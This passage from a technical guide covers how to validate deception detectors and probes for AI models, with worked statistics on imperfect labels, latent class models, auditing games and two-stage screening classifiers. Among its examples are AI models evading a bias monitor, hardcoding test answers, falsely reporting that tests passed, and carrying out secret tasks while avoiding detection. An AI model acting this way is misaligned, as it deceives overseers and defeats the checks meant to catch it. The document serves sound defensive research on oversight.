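6. Give the number of cases and an interval for each kind. If the detector catches 80%, the 95% interval is 44–97% with 10 cases, 61–92% with 30 and 71–87% with 100. These intervals assume independent cases. A hundred transcripts from one model organism reveal little about the sensitivity on a different organism.
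7. Base any claim of safety on the lower end of the interval for the kind in question. For denials of a hidden goal in the table, that is 15%, so by the rule of three 10,000 transcripts without a single flag would exclude only rates above 20 in 10,000.

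## Validating a detector when no label can be fully trusted

Every error rate so far depends on knowing which cases were real. Instructed lies and sleeper agents seemed easy to label because the researchers had arranged the misbehaviour themselves, but an arranged lie may not be the kind of deception that people worry about. Labels can also be wrong. Hopkins and colleagues changed a quarter of theirs after a review. Bad labels can therefore make a detector look worse or better than it is.

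### What counts as a real case

Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (November 2025) that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label for testing such a detector. They want to detect strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Labelling a transcript as strategically deceptive therefore requires claims about what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

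One difficulty is that behaviour that looks like strategic deception may be a conditioned response. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs strategically, based on what he expects his opponent to think. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned through rewards to assess loan applications. It writes a summary of each application, and a second copy of the model makes the decision from the summary. Training rewards it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model ends up describing the disfavoured applicants more critically, which gets the bias past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit more likely because the training was so narrow, but they would want further experiments before labelling the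 behaviour. If a detector of strategic deception does not flag this model, we cannot tell whether it missed a case.

A second problem is that the model may be role-playing. In one item from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and has a security incident to hide. When the President asks whether the documents are safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro assures him that they are, which MASK would label as dishonest. But Gemini also wrote stage directions, such as snapping to attention, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked it who would be most likely to write such prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers. If Gemini was writing fiction, it was no more trying to deceive anyone than a novelist whose character lies, so a probe for deceptive intent may have nothing to detect.

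The third problem is that a prompt can change what the model believes. Many data sets label an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the same model said in a neutral setting. Smith's team told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and it took extensive interrogation or something close to a jailbreak to make it say otherwise. When the prompt instead told it to pretend to be Qwen, it stopped when simply asked to. The researchers infer that the first prompt changed the model's belief. If so, its answer was an honest mistake that this labeling rule would count as a lie.

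Labels can also miss deception. In another MASK item, a church's staff know the building has rodents, and a visitor asks whether they are aware of any. The model admitted they were, but invented details, including a professional pest control service. MASK checks only whether the model lied about the staff's awareness, so it labelled the answer honest. An automatic rater that read the whole transcript rated it deceptive. Across the benchmark, the rater and the labels often disagreed, and when Smith's team read such cases, they frequently agreed with the rater.

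### Workarounds and replies

Smith and colleagues consider five ways round these problems. They find all of them useful and none sufficient.

One approach is to detect statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its motive. Such statements are much easier to elicit than strategic deception. But a model can be mistaken, or can have learned to give a wrong answer without representing it as wrong, so the researcher still has to establish what it believes. It is also unclear whether a line the model speaks while playing a role counts as a known falsehood.

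Researchers could also take their labels from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is hard to dispute. However, this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't mention it in its reasoning. A probe that only recognised written talk of deceiving would get a perfect score against these labels, but it would miss the unwritten deception that people want a probe to detect.

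Training a model to have a known disposition, to create a "model organism", doesn't guarantee a correct label, because ordinary fine-tuning trains what a model does and may produce only a reflex instead of the disposition. Researchers can try to implant a false belief by training on documents that treat it as true, but then they have to check that the model believes it, using the same methods as for any other belief. If they also train the model to hide the belief, those checks stop working. Smith's team sees more promise in beliefs that affect behavior, such as an assumption about the user's gender, because the behavior remains visible even when the model denies the belief.

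A fourth option is to study deception that arises in real tasks. An agent that edits files or runs tests leaves a record of its actions, and an action that contradicts a statement is better evidence of deception than two contradictory statements. But there are more possible innocent explanations for a contradiction in a real task, and current models may not deceive strategically in such tasks at all.

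Finally, the researchers don't rule out that a detector trained on simple lies could also work on strategic deception. But they argue that nobody could demonstrate this without trustworthy examples, and that a developer would need such a demonstration before pausing a deployment because of a probe.

Some people who build lie detectors accept nearly all of this but remain optimistic because of the first workaround. They argue that researchers can measure whether a model believes many factual statements, for example by checking that it answers consistently when the question is rephrased or the context changes. They then expect to be able to detect when the model asserts something it believes to be false. This seems right for plain facts, but it helps less when a model misleads by selecting true statements. Smith's team also points out that consistent answers are weak evidence of belief if the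 model is keeping up a lie.

Another reply is that the distinction between deceiving and playing a deceiver may not be clear for a language model. A human actor has a real personality and will drop the role if the theatre catches fire. A language model learned to imitate many writers, and its helpful assistant persona may be only the role it plays most often. On this view, whether the model is playing a role matters less than whether it would drop the role if the stakes were real, which is hard to test safely. An operator who worries about harmful actions can reasonably count role play as a real case when the actions have real effects, and exclude it when the output is only a story.

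Smith and colleagues propose one test that avoids labelling individual statements. Two equally good players compete at a game that rewards lying, and one of them has the lie detector. Without it, each should win half the games, so if the player with the detector wins clearly more, the detector must provide some information. To have an 80% chance of confirming an improvement from 50% to 55%, the researchers would need nearly 800 games. They would also have to vary the game, since in some games a detector could succeed just by recognising which role a player has. Even then, they could not calculate the detector's sensitivity from the win rate.

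### What a faulty reference does to the numbers

Most validation studies will go on using labels that are partly wrong, so it is worth knowing how much damage the errors do. Take 100,000 transcripts, of which 1,000 are deceptive, and a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The researchers can't see the truth. They compare the detector with a reference standard, perhaps a group of readers, that recognises 70% of the deceptive transcripts and wrongly condemns 2% of the honest ones. If the detector and the reference make their errors independently, the transcripts divide as follows:

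| | Reference: deceptive | Reference: honest |
|---|---|---|
| Really deceptive, flagged | 630 | 270 |
| Really deceptive, not flagged | 70 | 30 |
| Really honest, flagged | 20 | 970 |
| Really honest, not flagged | 1,960 | 96,050 |

The reference labels 2,680 transcripts as deceptive, and the detector flags 650 of them. Its sensitivity therefore appears to be 650 / 2,680, or about 24%, but its true sensitivity is 90%. The estimate is too low because it counts as misses 1,960 honest transcripts that the reference mislabeled and the detector correctly did not flag.

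Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive the general formula. With prevalence π, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f for the detector, and s_r and f_r for the reference, it is

apparent sensitivity = [π·s·s_r + (1 − π)·f·f_r] / [π·s_r + (1 − π)·f_r]

If f_r is zero, meaning the reference never labels an honest transcript deceptive, this reduces to s. The reference can then miss many real cases without biasing the estimate, as long as its misses are independent of the detector's. In the example, a reference that caught every deceptive transcript but still mislabeled 2% of the honest ones would raise the apparent sensitivity only to 31%. One that still caught 70% of the deceptive transcripts but mislabeled only 0.1% of the honest ones would raise it to 79%. When real cases are rare, it is therefore better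 to spend effort on confirming the positive labels than on finding every real case.

The effect depends strongly on prevalence. With the same detector and reference, the apparent sensitivity is 88% if half the transcripts are deceptive, 72% if a tenth are, and 1.3% if 1 in 10,000 are. Lies make up about half, or at least a large share, of most published test sets, so label errors have little visible effect there. A developer who later used the same readers to validate the detector on live traffic would measure a far lower sensitivity and might discard a good detector.

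These figures assume that the detector and the reference err independently. If they instead err on the same transcripts as often as their error rates allow, all 990 of the detector's false alarms fall among the 1,980 honest transcripts that the reference labeled deceptive, and the reference misses all 100 deceptive transcripts that the detector misses. Both then flag 700 deceptive and 990 honest transcripts, so the detector's apparent sensitivity rises to 1,690 / 2,680, or 63%, which is still too low. The other measures are now too high. Apparent specificity is 99.8% instead of 99%, and 89% of the detector's flags appear correct when only 48% are.

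Shared errors can also make sensitivity look too high. Suppose only half of all deceptive transcripts contain written reasoning about the deception. If the labels come from that reasoning and the probe also responds only to it, the probe will catch every labelled case and appear to have 100% sensitivity, when its real sensitivity is 50%. Nothing in the validation data would reveal the difference.

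If researchers know the reference's error rates, they can correct for them. In the example, if the errors are independent, the correction recovers the detector's true sensitivity of 90%. However, a small mistake in the assumed error rates can change the result a lot. The reference's true specificity is 98%. If researchers assume it is 98.1%, the corrected sensitivity is 79%, and if they assume 97.9%, it is an impossible 105%.

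### What medicine does without a gold standard

Doctors have worked for decades with reference tests that are sometimes wrong. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on the subject and describes several methods that combine imperfect tests. All of these methods have counterparts in AI.

A composite reference combines tests by a fixed rule. Suppose two references each have the 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity used above, and err independently. If a transcript counts as deceptive only when both references flag it, the composite flags 49% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 0.04% of honest ones. The detector's apparent sensitivity is then 83%. If one flag is enough, the composite flags 91% of deceptive transcripts but also 4% of honest ones, and the detector's apparent sensitivity falls to 18%. Requiring agreement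 is clearly better for a rare condition. However, the deceptive transcripts that both references flag may be the obvious ones, so the 83% may apply only to those.

Expert panels decide each case by discussion or vote. For transcripts, several people or several models read the same text with all the background information. They shouldn't see the detector's score, because it would influence the labels used to judge the detector. A panel can correct careless errors like the one about the church, but it can't determine whether a model believed its own words if nothing in the text shows this. Adding more readers doesn't help when they all lack the same information.

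Medical researchers use the term discrepant analysis for rechecking only the cases where a test and the reference disagree. Subtil and colleagues report that most critics reject it because it usually makes the test look better than it is. AI researchers do something similar when they reread a probe's false alarms and relabel those that look deceptive after all. Neither practice rechecks cases where the detector and the reference are both wrong. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe rechecking a sample of the agreements too as a partial remedy, but they want more research on whether this removes enough of the bias.

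### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

A latent class model estimates the error rates of several tests without treating any of them as the reference. It assumes that every case belongs to one of two hidden classes, real or not. Fitting it means finding the prevalence and error rates that best explain how often each combination of test results occurs. This first requires at least as many independent frequencies in the data as there are unknown rates to estimate.

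Two tests applied to one population give four possible results: both positive, only the first positive, only the second positive, and neither positive. The total is fixed, so only three of the four counts are independent. But there are five unknowns: the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity. In general, t tests in g populations give g × (2^t − 1) independent counts for g + 2t unknowns.

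| Design | Independent numbers | Unknowns | Enough numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, one population | 1 | 3 | No |
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 | No |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 | Yes |

Suppose two detectors screen the same 1,000 transcripts. Both flag 50, each flags another 50 alone, and neither flags the remaining 850. One explanation is that 200 transcripts are deceptive and each detector catches half of them with no false alarms. Another is that 100 are deceptive, and each detector catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 3.3% of the rest. Both explanations predict the same four counts, but under the second, 30% of each detector's flags are false alarms. With two detectors and one population, a larger sample would not show which explanation is right.

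A second population can distinguish the two explanations, because the number of transcripts flagged by both detectors should differ between them. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) explains that Hui and Walter worked out the rules for such designs in 1980. Suppose each detector flags 47 of another 1,000 transcripts from a setting where deception is rarer. If there are no false alarms and each detector catches half the real cases, there must be 94 real cases, and both detectors should flag the same 23 or 24 of them. Under the other explanation, there are about 20 real cases, and both detectors should flag the same 11 or so transcripts.

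The method requires two populations with clearly different prevalences, and each detector's error rates must be the same in both. The second requirement is doubtful for AI. A developer might use staged tests as the high-prevalence population and live traffic as the low-prevalence one, but a probe may be far more sensitive to staged lies than to deception in live traffic. Using three detectors on one population avoids this assumption.

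All these designs also require the tests to err independently given the truth. Among honest transcripts, for example, a false alarm from one detector must not make a false alarm from another more likely. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of a bacterial infection in sheep and goats, did not assume independence for two of its four tests because both measured the same biological process. It added terms to the model for their shared errors.

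Detectors trained on the same labels resemble those two tests. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts are deceptive and 300 are harmless role play. Three detectors were trained on labels that counted role play as deception, so each flags 90% of both kinds and 1% of everything else. A latent class model will find a hidden class of 400 transcripts and estimate that each detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The model will fit perfectly, because the detectors are independent once we know whether a transcript belongs to that class. But the class contains both deception and role play, so the estimates describe how well the detectors find either one. If we take the class to be deception alone, we will put its prevalence at 4% when it is 1%, and conclude that 79% of each detector's flags are correct when only 20% are.

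A model can allow for shared errors, but each extra term uses up one of the few independent numbers in the data. The choice of terms also greatly affects the estimates. In an example from Lewis and Torgerson with three tests on 200 subjects, the estimated prevalence was 36.2% when the model allowed two of the tests to be correlated and 18.3% when it assumed independence. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions about dependence all fitted the data well but gave different sensitivities and specificities, so a good fit can't show which model is right.

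An analyst with too few independent numbers can supply prior estimates instead, such as a specificity of around 90% for a test. Veterinarians can sometimes justify such figures from long experience with a test. Nobody has comparable experience with deception detectors, so the result would largely reflect the analyst's guess.

The most useful lesson from this work is to choose sources of evidence that fail for different reasons. Lewis and Torgerson consider it defensible to assume that tests are independent when they rely on different biology, such as an examination of diseased organs and a test for a microbe's genetic material. For an AI agent, the sources might be a probe, a reader who sees only the transcript, and a log of the agent's actions. If the agent reports that all tests passed and the log shows that it never ran them, the log establishes that the report is false without relying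 on anyone's labels for deception, but it doesn't establish why the agent made the false report.

### Planting the answer

In an auditing game, one team provides the label by training a hidden behaviour into a model, and another team, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, has to find it. *AuditBench* recounts that in a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four such teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. With four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

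*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit any number of times. Its 56 models cover 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations on AI safety. Each behaviour has four versions because the researchers used two ways to teach it, example conversations or documents describing it, and combined each with two ways to train the model not to confess. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model, then submits ten guesses about its behaviour and succeeds if any one matches. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

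The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used a second model to write many varied text openings that the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that use the audited model's internals did less well. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on average.

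A correct signal doesn't always lead to a correct conclusion. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to tests, SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent investigating the model saw this, then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, SAE features raised the detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8, though two of the tools without access to internals reached 15.

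These games measure whether a tool helps an investigator reach the truth, which is closer to its real use than an AUROC is. They aren't a full validation, because every model has a planted behaviour and the results therefore can't give a false-positive rate for harmless models. The models are also playing a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, named in their system prompt, which again raises the question of role play. We can reliably label a model as having the planted behaviour, but whether it intends to deceive is as uncertain as before. As with the sleeper agents, the training may also have left unusually clear traces in the activations.

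According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), researchers at the February 2026 workshop proposed about 30 ways to evaluate lie detectors. They gave the highest rating to a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task without setting off the other team's monitor, and the other team may interrogate the model. They gave low ratings to tests in which a model is simply told to lie, which they considered too easy or too unlike realistic deception.

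### Checking what the probe reads

Researchers can also test a probe without knowing the label of every case, by checking whether it responds to the right thing. An informal audit published in 2026 examined a probe meant to detect whether a model believed it was being monitored. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when the auditor deleted a single tag from the prompts, while deleting a random passage of the same length made almost no difference. Removing the probe's direction from the activations did not change the model's behaviour. The auditor concluded that the probe had detected the tag.

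The deletion alone doesn't prove this. The model could tell that it was being monitored only from the tag, so a probe that read a belief would also have failed without it. A better check would state the same fact in new words, or keep the tag and add that it no longer applies. The probe's output should follow the meaning in these tests only if it reads the belief. Still, the original score of 1.00 was no evidence of a belief, because a text search for the tag would have scored the same. Every validation should include such a baseline, which classifies the cases by the text's wording, length or other superficial properties.

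Causal checks change the activations and watch what the model does. If v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and a is a list of activations, then

- adding the direction gives a + k·v, for some chosen strength k
- removing it gives a − (a·v)·v, where a·v is the sum of the products of matching entries.

Suppose a model's activations are a = (2, 1) and the probe's direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). Then a·v = 2, and subtracting 2v from a leaves (0.8, −0.6). The probe's weighted sum is now zero, so it can no longer detect anything, and everything at right angles to v is unchanged. If removing v also changes the model's behaviour, and removing a random direction does not, the model was probably using the information along v.

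Adding a direction gives weaker evidence than removing it, because a strong enough push can disturb a model in ways that have little to do with its normal operation. The same informal audit tried both on a known direction for refusing harmful requests. Removing it cut refusals from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed them by two points. Pushing against it reduced refusals by 18 points, but pushing along an unrelated direction changed them by 17. In *AuditBench*, adding a direction for honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%, and the steered models often reported faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

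A detector can pass a causal check and still be inaccurate. It can also be useful despite failing one, because a probe may read a by-product that reliably accompanies deception but has no influence on it. A thermometer, for example, is a good test for fever even though cooling the thermometer doesn't cure the patient. But the by-product may stop accompanying deception when the setting changes, so a probe without causal support needs more testing on new kinds of cases.

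A failed removal can also mean that there is no single direction to remove. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, compare deception to a chess program's knowledge that one move is better than another. This knowledge comes from the whole search through possible moves, and no single variable contains it. If deception is like that, they suggest looking for simpler abilities it requires, such as predicting what another person will believe. Models use these abilities often enough in ordinary use for researchers to collect examples, but a model may also predict a user's beliefs just to explain something well.

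### What a validation report should state about its labels

Almost all participants in the FAR.AI workshop agreed that a serious study of deception detection must explain how it established the truth and which assumptions its method depends on. The list below makes this more specific and adds points that follow from the arithmetic above.

1. The definition of a positive case. State whether it requires an intention to deceive, a statement the model believes to be false, or only a contradiction. Say how the labels treat role play, obedience to an instruction, and honest mistakes.
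2. The evidence about belief. Explain how the researchers established what the model believed, and whether they did so in the same context as the supposed lie or in a different one.
3. The origin of the cases. Say which were instructed, trained or spontaneous, and whether the tested model wrote the text itself.
4. The labeller. Name the people, model or rule that assigned the labels, and list what they could see. Confirm that they didn't see the detector's score.
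5. The error rate of the labels. Have a second, better-informed reviewer check random samples of positive and negative labels, including cases where the detector and the label agree. Report how many labels changed in each direction.
6. The effect of those errors. Recalculate sensitivity and specificity for the plausible range of label errors, at the prevalence of the test set and at the expected prevalence in use. Then repeat the calculation with ambiguous cases counted as positive, as negative, and left out.
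7. Shared origins. Disclose any training data, labels, base model or written reasoning that both the detector and the reference depend on. If there are any, don't treat agreement between them as independent confirmation.
8. Simple alternatives. Report the score of a classifier that uses only superficial features of the text, and the result of rewording or cancelling the cues that separate the two groups.
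9. Causal evidence. If the report claims that the model uses the signal, give the effect of removing the direction beside the effect of removing random ones.
10. Conditions that would invalidate the labels. For example, labels taken from written reasoning become useless if a later model stops writing down its intentions.

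## Using an internal signal to choose what gets a closer look

In the earlier example, a probe screened a million transcripts and flagged 10,094 for review, but only 95 of those flags were correct. An operator who can't spare the 1,680 hours needed to read them all can put a second automatic test between the probe and the reviewers. This test can be slow and expensive because it examines only the 1% of transcripts that the probe flagged.

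### How two tests combine

Suppose a transcript reaches the reviewers only if both tests flag it. If the tests make their errors independently, the sensitivities multiply, and so do the false-positive rates:

combined sensitivity = s_1 × s_2

combined false-positive rate = f_1 × f_2

In the same example of a million transcripts with 100 real cases, the probe has 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, and the second test has 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

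1. The probe flags 95 real cases and 9,999 harmless transcripts.
2. The second test confirms 90% of the 95, or 85.5 on average, and 0.1% of the 9,999, or 10.
3. Reviewers receive about 96 flags. The PPV is 85.5 / 95.5, or 90%, and reading them all takes 16 hours.

The odds form gives the same answer. The two likelihood ratios, 95 and 900, multiply to 85,500, which turns prior odds of 1 to 9,999 into odds of about 8.6 to 1.

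Running the probe first reduces false alarms as well as computation. If the second test ran alone on all million transcripts, it would flag 90 real cases and 1,000 harmless ones, a PPV of 8%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) saw a mild version of this effect at Anthropic, reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. A first stage that used little compute, followed by their strongest classifier, sometimes did slightly better than that classifier alone. They think the two stages' errors were uncorrelated, so the first stage removed many more would-be false alarms than real cases.

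The drawback is lower sensitivity. The two tests together miss 14.5 real cases on average, compared with 5 for the probe alone. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that a case the first test misses never reaches the second. It therefore makes sense to give the first test a loose threshold. If the probe caught 99% of real cases at a 5% false-positive rate, the pair would find 89 real cases, with 50 false alarms. That is 3.6 more real cases and 40 more false alarms, and the second test would have to examine five times as many transcripts.

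### When both tests make the same mistakes

The PPV of 90% depends heavily on the two tests making independent errors. If the second test wrongly confirms 5% of the probe's false alarms instead of 0.1%, reviewers receive 500 harmless transcripts along with the 85.5 true positives. The PPV then falls to 15%, and the reading takes 98 hours.

The second test could do this badly and still have a false-positive rate of 0.1% on harmless traffic as a whole. It would flag 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless transcripts, and half of those would happen to be ones the probe had also flagged. Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation ρ between the two tests' results on harmless cases:

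P(both flag | harmless) = f_1·f_2 + ρ × √(f_1·(1 − f_1)·f_2·(1 − f_2))

When the correlation ρ is 0, the tests are independent. A correlation of only 0.16 lowers the PPV to 15%. The highest correlation possible at these error rates is about 0.31. At that value, the probe flags every harmless transcript that the second test flags, and the PPV is 8%.

Overlap between the tests matters much less among the real cases. With sensitivities of 95% and 90%, the share of real cases that both tests catch must lie between 85% and 90%, whatever the correlation. Overlap can even help, because the second test will confirm more of the real cases flagged by the first if both tend to detect the same ones.

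An overlap of 5% is realistic. The figures in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* allow a rough estimate for detectors of cyberattack requests. As calculated earlier, if one harmless prompt in twenty is a hard negative, hard negatives cause about a third of the selected probe's false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could serve as the second stage, flags 0.3% of ordinary prompts and 14.1% of hard negatives. Even if the two err independently within each group, Flash will confirm

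0.665 × 0.3% + 0.335 × 14.1% ≈ 4.9%

of the probe's false alarms. Its rate on all harmless prompts in this mix is 1.0%. The second stage does worse than expected because the first stage has sent it a concentrated sample of difficult cases.

Using language models at both stages may increase the overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are individually accurate, or when they have the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. None of these studies measured false alarms on transcripts, and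 their correlations can't go into the formula above, but they are a good reason not to count three language models that agree as three independent opinions.

A probe followed by a language model may be a better combination. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared a probe with two classifiers built from separate language models, all trained on similar data. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. But they measured this on attempted attacks, so it is little evidence that the detectors also raise false alarms on different inputs.

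An operator can directly measure how often the second test wrongly confirms the probe's false alarms. They run the second test on the transcripts the probe flagged, read the ones it confirms, and count how many are harmless. If the second test confirms 50 harmless transcripts out of roughly 1,000 false alarms, the rate to use in the calculation is 5%, even if the test's developer reports a different rate for ordinary traffic.

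### Anthropic's two-stage filter

Anthropic and Google have both developed two-stage screens with a probe as the first stage. Both screens look for misuse by users, not for dangerous dispositions in the model. Anthropic's looks for exchanges in which the model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

An earlier version of Anthropic's system used language models for both stages. The first model, about a third the size of the second, read every exchange. The developers set its threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second model. The first stage still used most of the compute. If the second model uses 1 unit of compute to read an exchange and the first uses a third of a unit, the average per exchange is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that.

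In January 2026, Anthropic described a version that replaces the first model with a linear probe on the protected model's activations. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier a weight of 0.45. In December 2025, Anthropic tested this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without acting on it.

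| System | Traffic sent to a second stage | Production traffic refused | Computation, compared with previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | none | 0.073% | 100% |
| Language model first | about 10% | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe first | about 5.5% | 0.050% | 3.5% |

In the shadow deployment, "refused" means the system would have refused the exchange. The second stage confirmed roughly 1 in 110 of the exchanges the probe sent to it.

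Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% it reported for its first classifiers in 2025, which makes the improvement from the probe look larger than it was. In its later tests, the previous generation had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the version without a probe refused slightly less than the version with one. The probe did clearly reduce the compute required, by a factor of eight.

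### What a flag rate reveals

The 0.05% is a flag rate, so it includes both real attacks and false alarms. False alarms therefore can't exceed 0.05% of traffic, or 500 in a million exchanges. This upper limit is useful because it requires no labels. But it doesn't give the PPV, which also depends on how many attacks there are. Suppose the system catches 90% of them:

| Attacks among all exchanges | Attacks flagged per million exchanges | PPV at a flag rate of 0.05% |
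|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 18% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 360 | 72% |

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for a wider audience, describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. This is a reasonable approximation if attacks are so rare that nearly all flags are false, so the figure can't also be evidence that most flags are correct. Someone has to read a sample of the flagged exchanges to find out what share are correct, and even 50 would be enough to distinguish a PPV of 2% from one of 72%.

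### Choosing which transcripts to send on

The simplest rule is to send everything that scores above a threshold for a closer look, as Anthropic does. Google DeepMind used two thresholds in its experiments with Gemini. The system treated a prompt as harmless if the probe's score was below the lower threshold and as an attack if it was above the upper one. A language model judged only the prompts that scored in between.

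With about 8% of prompts in that band, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. At a cheaper setting, the combination still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to the language model eventually increased the error. Flash also did better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* warns, however, that the error bars are wide and most of the settings can't be reliably ranked.

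The upper threshold would be a problem when screening for something very rare. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,999 false alarms in the example scored above it. They would skip the second test, so even if all 95 real cases were correctly flagged, the PPV could be no higher than 95 / 1,095, or 9%. An operator screening for something this rare should send every high score to the second test, even the highest.

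McKenzie and colleagues sent a language model the most uncertain cases, the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median. They then averaged the probe's score with the language model's. For most of the language models they tried, this worked better than the probe or the language model alone, even when the language model was worse than the probe. It did not beat their best monitor, Llama-3.3-70B with a carefully chosen prompt, but it came close with much less computation.

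Their results support combining monitors, but their routing rule works only because half of the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, which put the median near the boundary between the two groups. If 1 transcript in 10,000 is a real case, the median transcript is clearly harmless. Out of a million transcripts, the rule would send on the middle 10%, ranked 450,000 to 550,000. The transcripts the probe flagged would all be in the top 10,094, so the second stage would receive none of the 95 real cases among them.

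Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, object to routing by uncertainty, even on balanced data, because a probe can be confidently wrong and such cases never go to the second stage. In one of their examples, a user asked for the best way to damage someone's car, and the probe confidently rated the conversation as low-stakes. The language model would have corrected this, but the probe was less certain about 99 of the 128 conversations in the batch, so the system kept the probe's answer. In another example, the probe correctly rated a routine report on a wrist scan as low-stakes, but the system consulted the language model, which was wrong.

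Their alternative is a second probe that predicts how much the language model would improve the answer. They define the value of sending on a conversation as

v = P_expert(correct label) − P_probe(correct label)

For the wrist scan, the probe gave the correct label a probability of 0.95 and the language model gave it almost 0, so v was about −0.95 and the conversation should not have gone to the language model. When up to 35% of conversations could go to the language model, this method's AUROC was 4.0 points higher than that of routing by uncertainty. Training the second probe requires labelled examples of both kinds, including some that the first probe gets wrong.

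### How the first stage limits the whole system

In the Gemini experiments, an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, looked like an excellent first stage on short prompts. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts and missed 10% of attacks. On very long prompts it raised no false alarms but missed 88% of attacks, so even a perfect second stage could catch only 12% of them. Training the same kind of probe on long prompts reduced the misses to 1.3% but was 22 times as expensive.

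Problems with false alarms can be just as hard to foresee. One linear probe that used a moving average over tokens flagged 1.0% of short ordinary prompts, 13.6% of very long harmless ones and 75.4% of harmless conversations about security. An operator who tested it only on short ordinary prompts would have planned a second stage for 1% of traffic, and that stage could have been overwhelmed on a platform for security professionals.

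For this reason, the Gemini team kept four separate sets of harmless prompts: short ordinary ones, short hard negatives, long conversations about security, and very long inputs. It also drew its test data from different sources than its training data. For instance, the ordinary prompts used to set thresholds were unrelated to coding, while those in the final test were all about coding. This is a more demanding test than holding back a random part of one data set. An operator of a two-stage screen should also record, for each set, how many of the first stage's false alarms the second stage confirms.

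### Verification bias

Reviewers in a two-stage screen see only the transcripts that the first stage flags. If an operator calculates sensitivity from those transcripts alone, the first stage will appear to have caught every real case, because nobody has checked the transcripts it didn't flag. Medical researchers call this verification bias.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. Doctors then biopsy most patients with an abnormal scan but only a few of the others.

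| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. Scaling the results up to all 500 patients lowers sensitivity to 57% (67 of 117 cancers) and raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

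The correction is simple but unstable. The corrected sensitivity would have been 87% if the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans had found one cancer instead of five, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers cite a real study of a test for cervical cancer that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. They calculated that one missed case would have reduced this to 70%.

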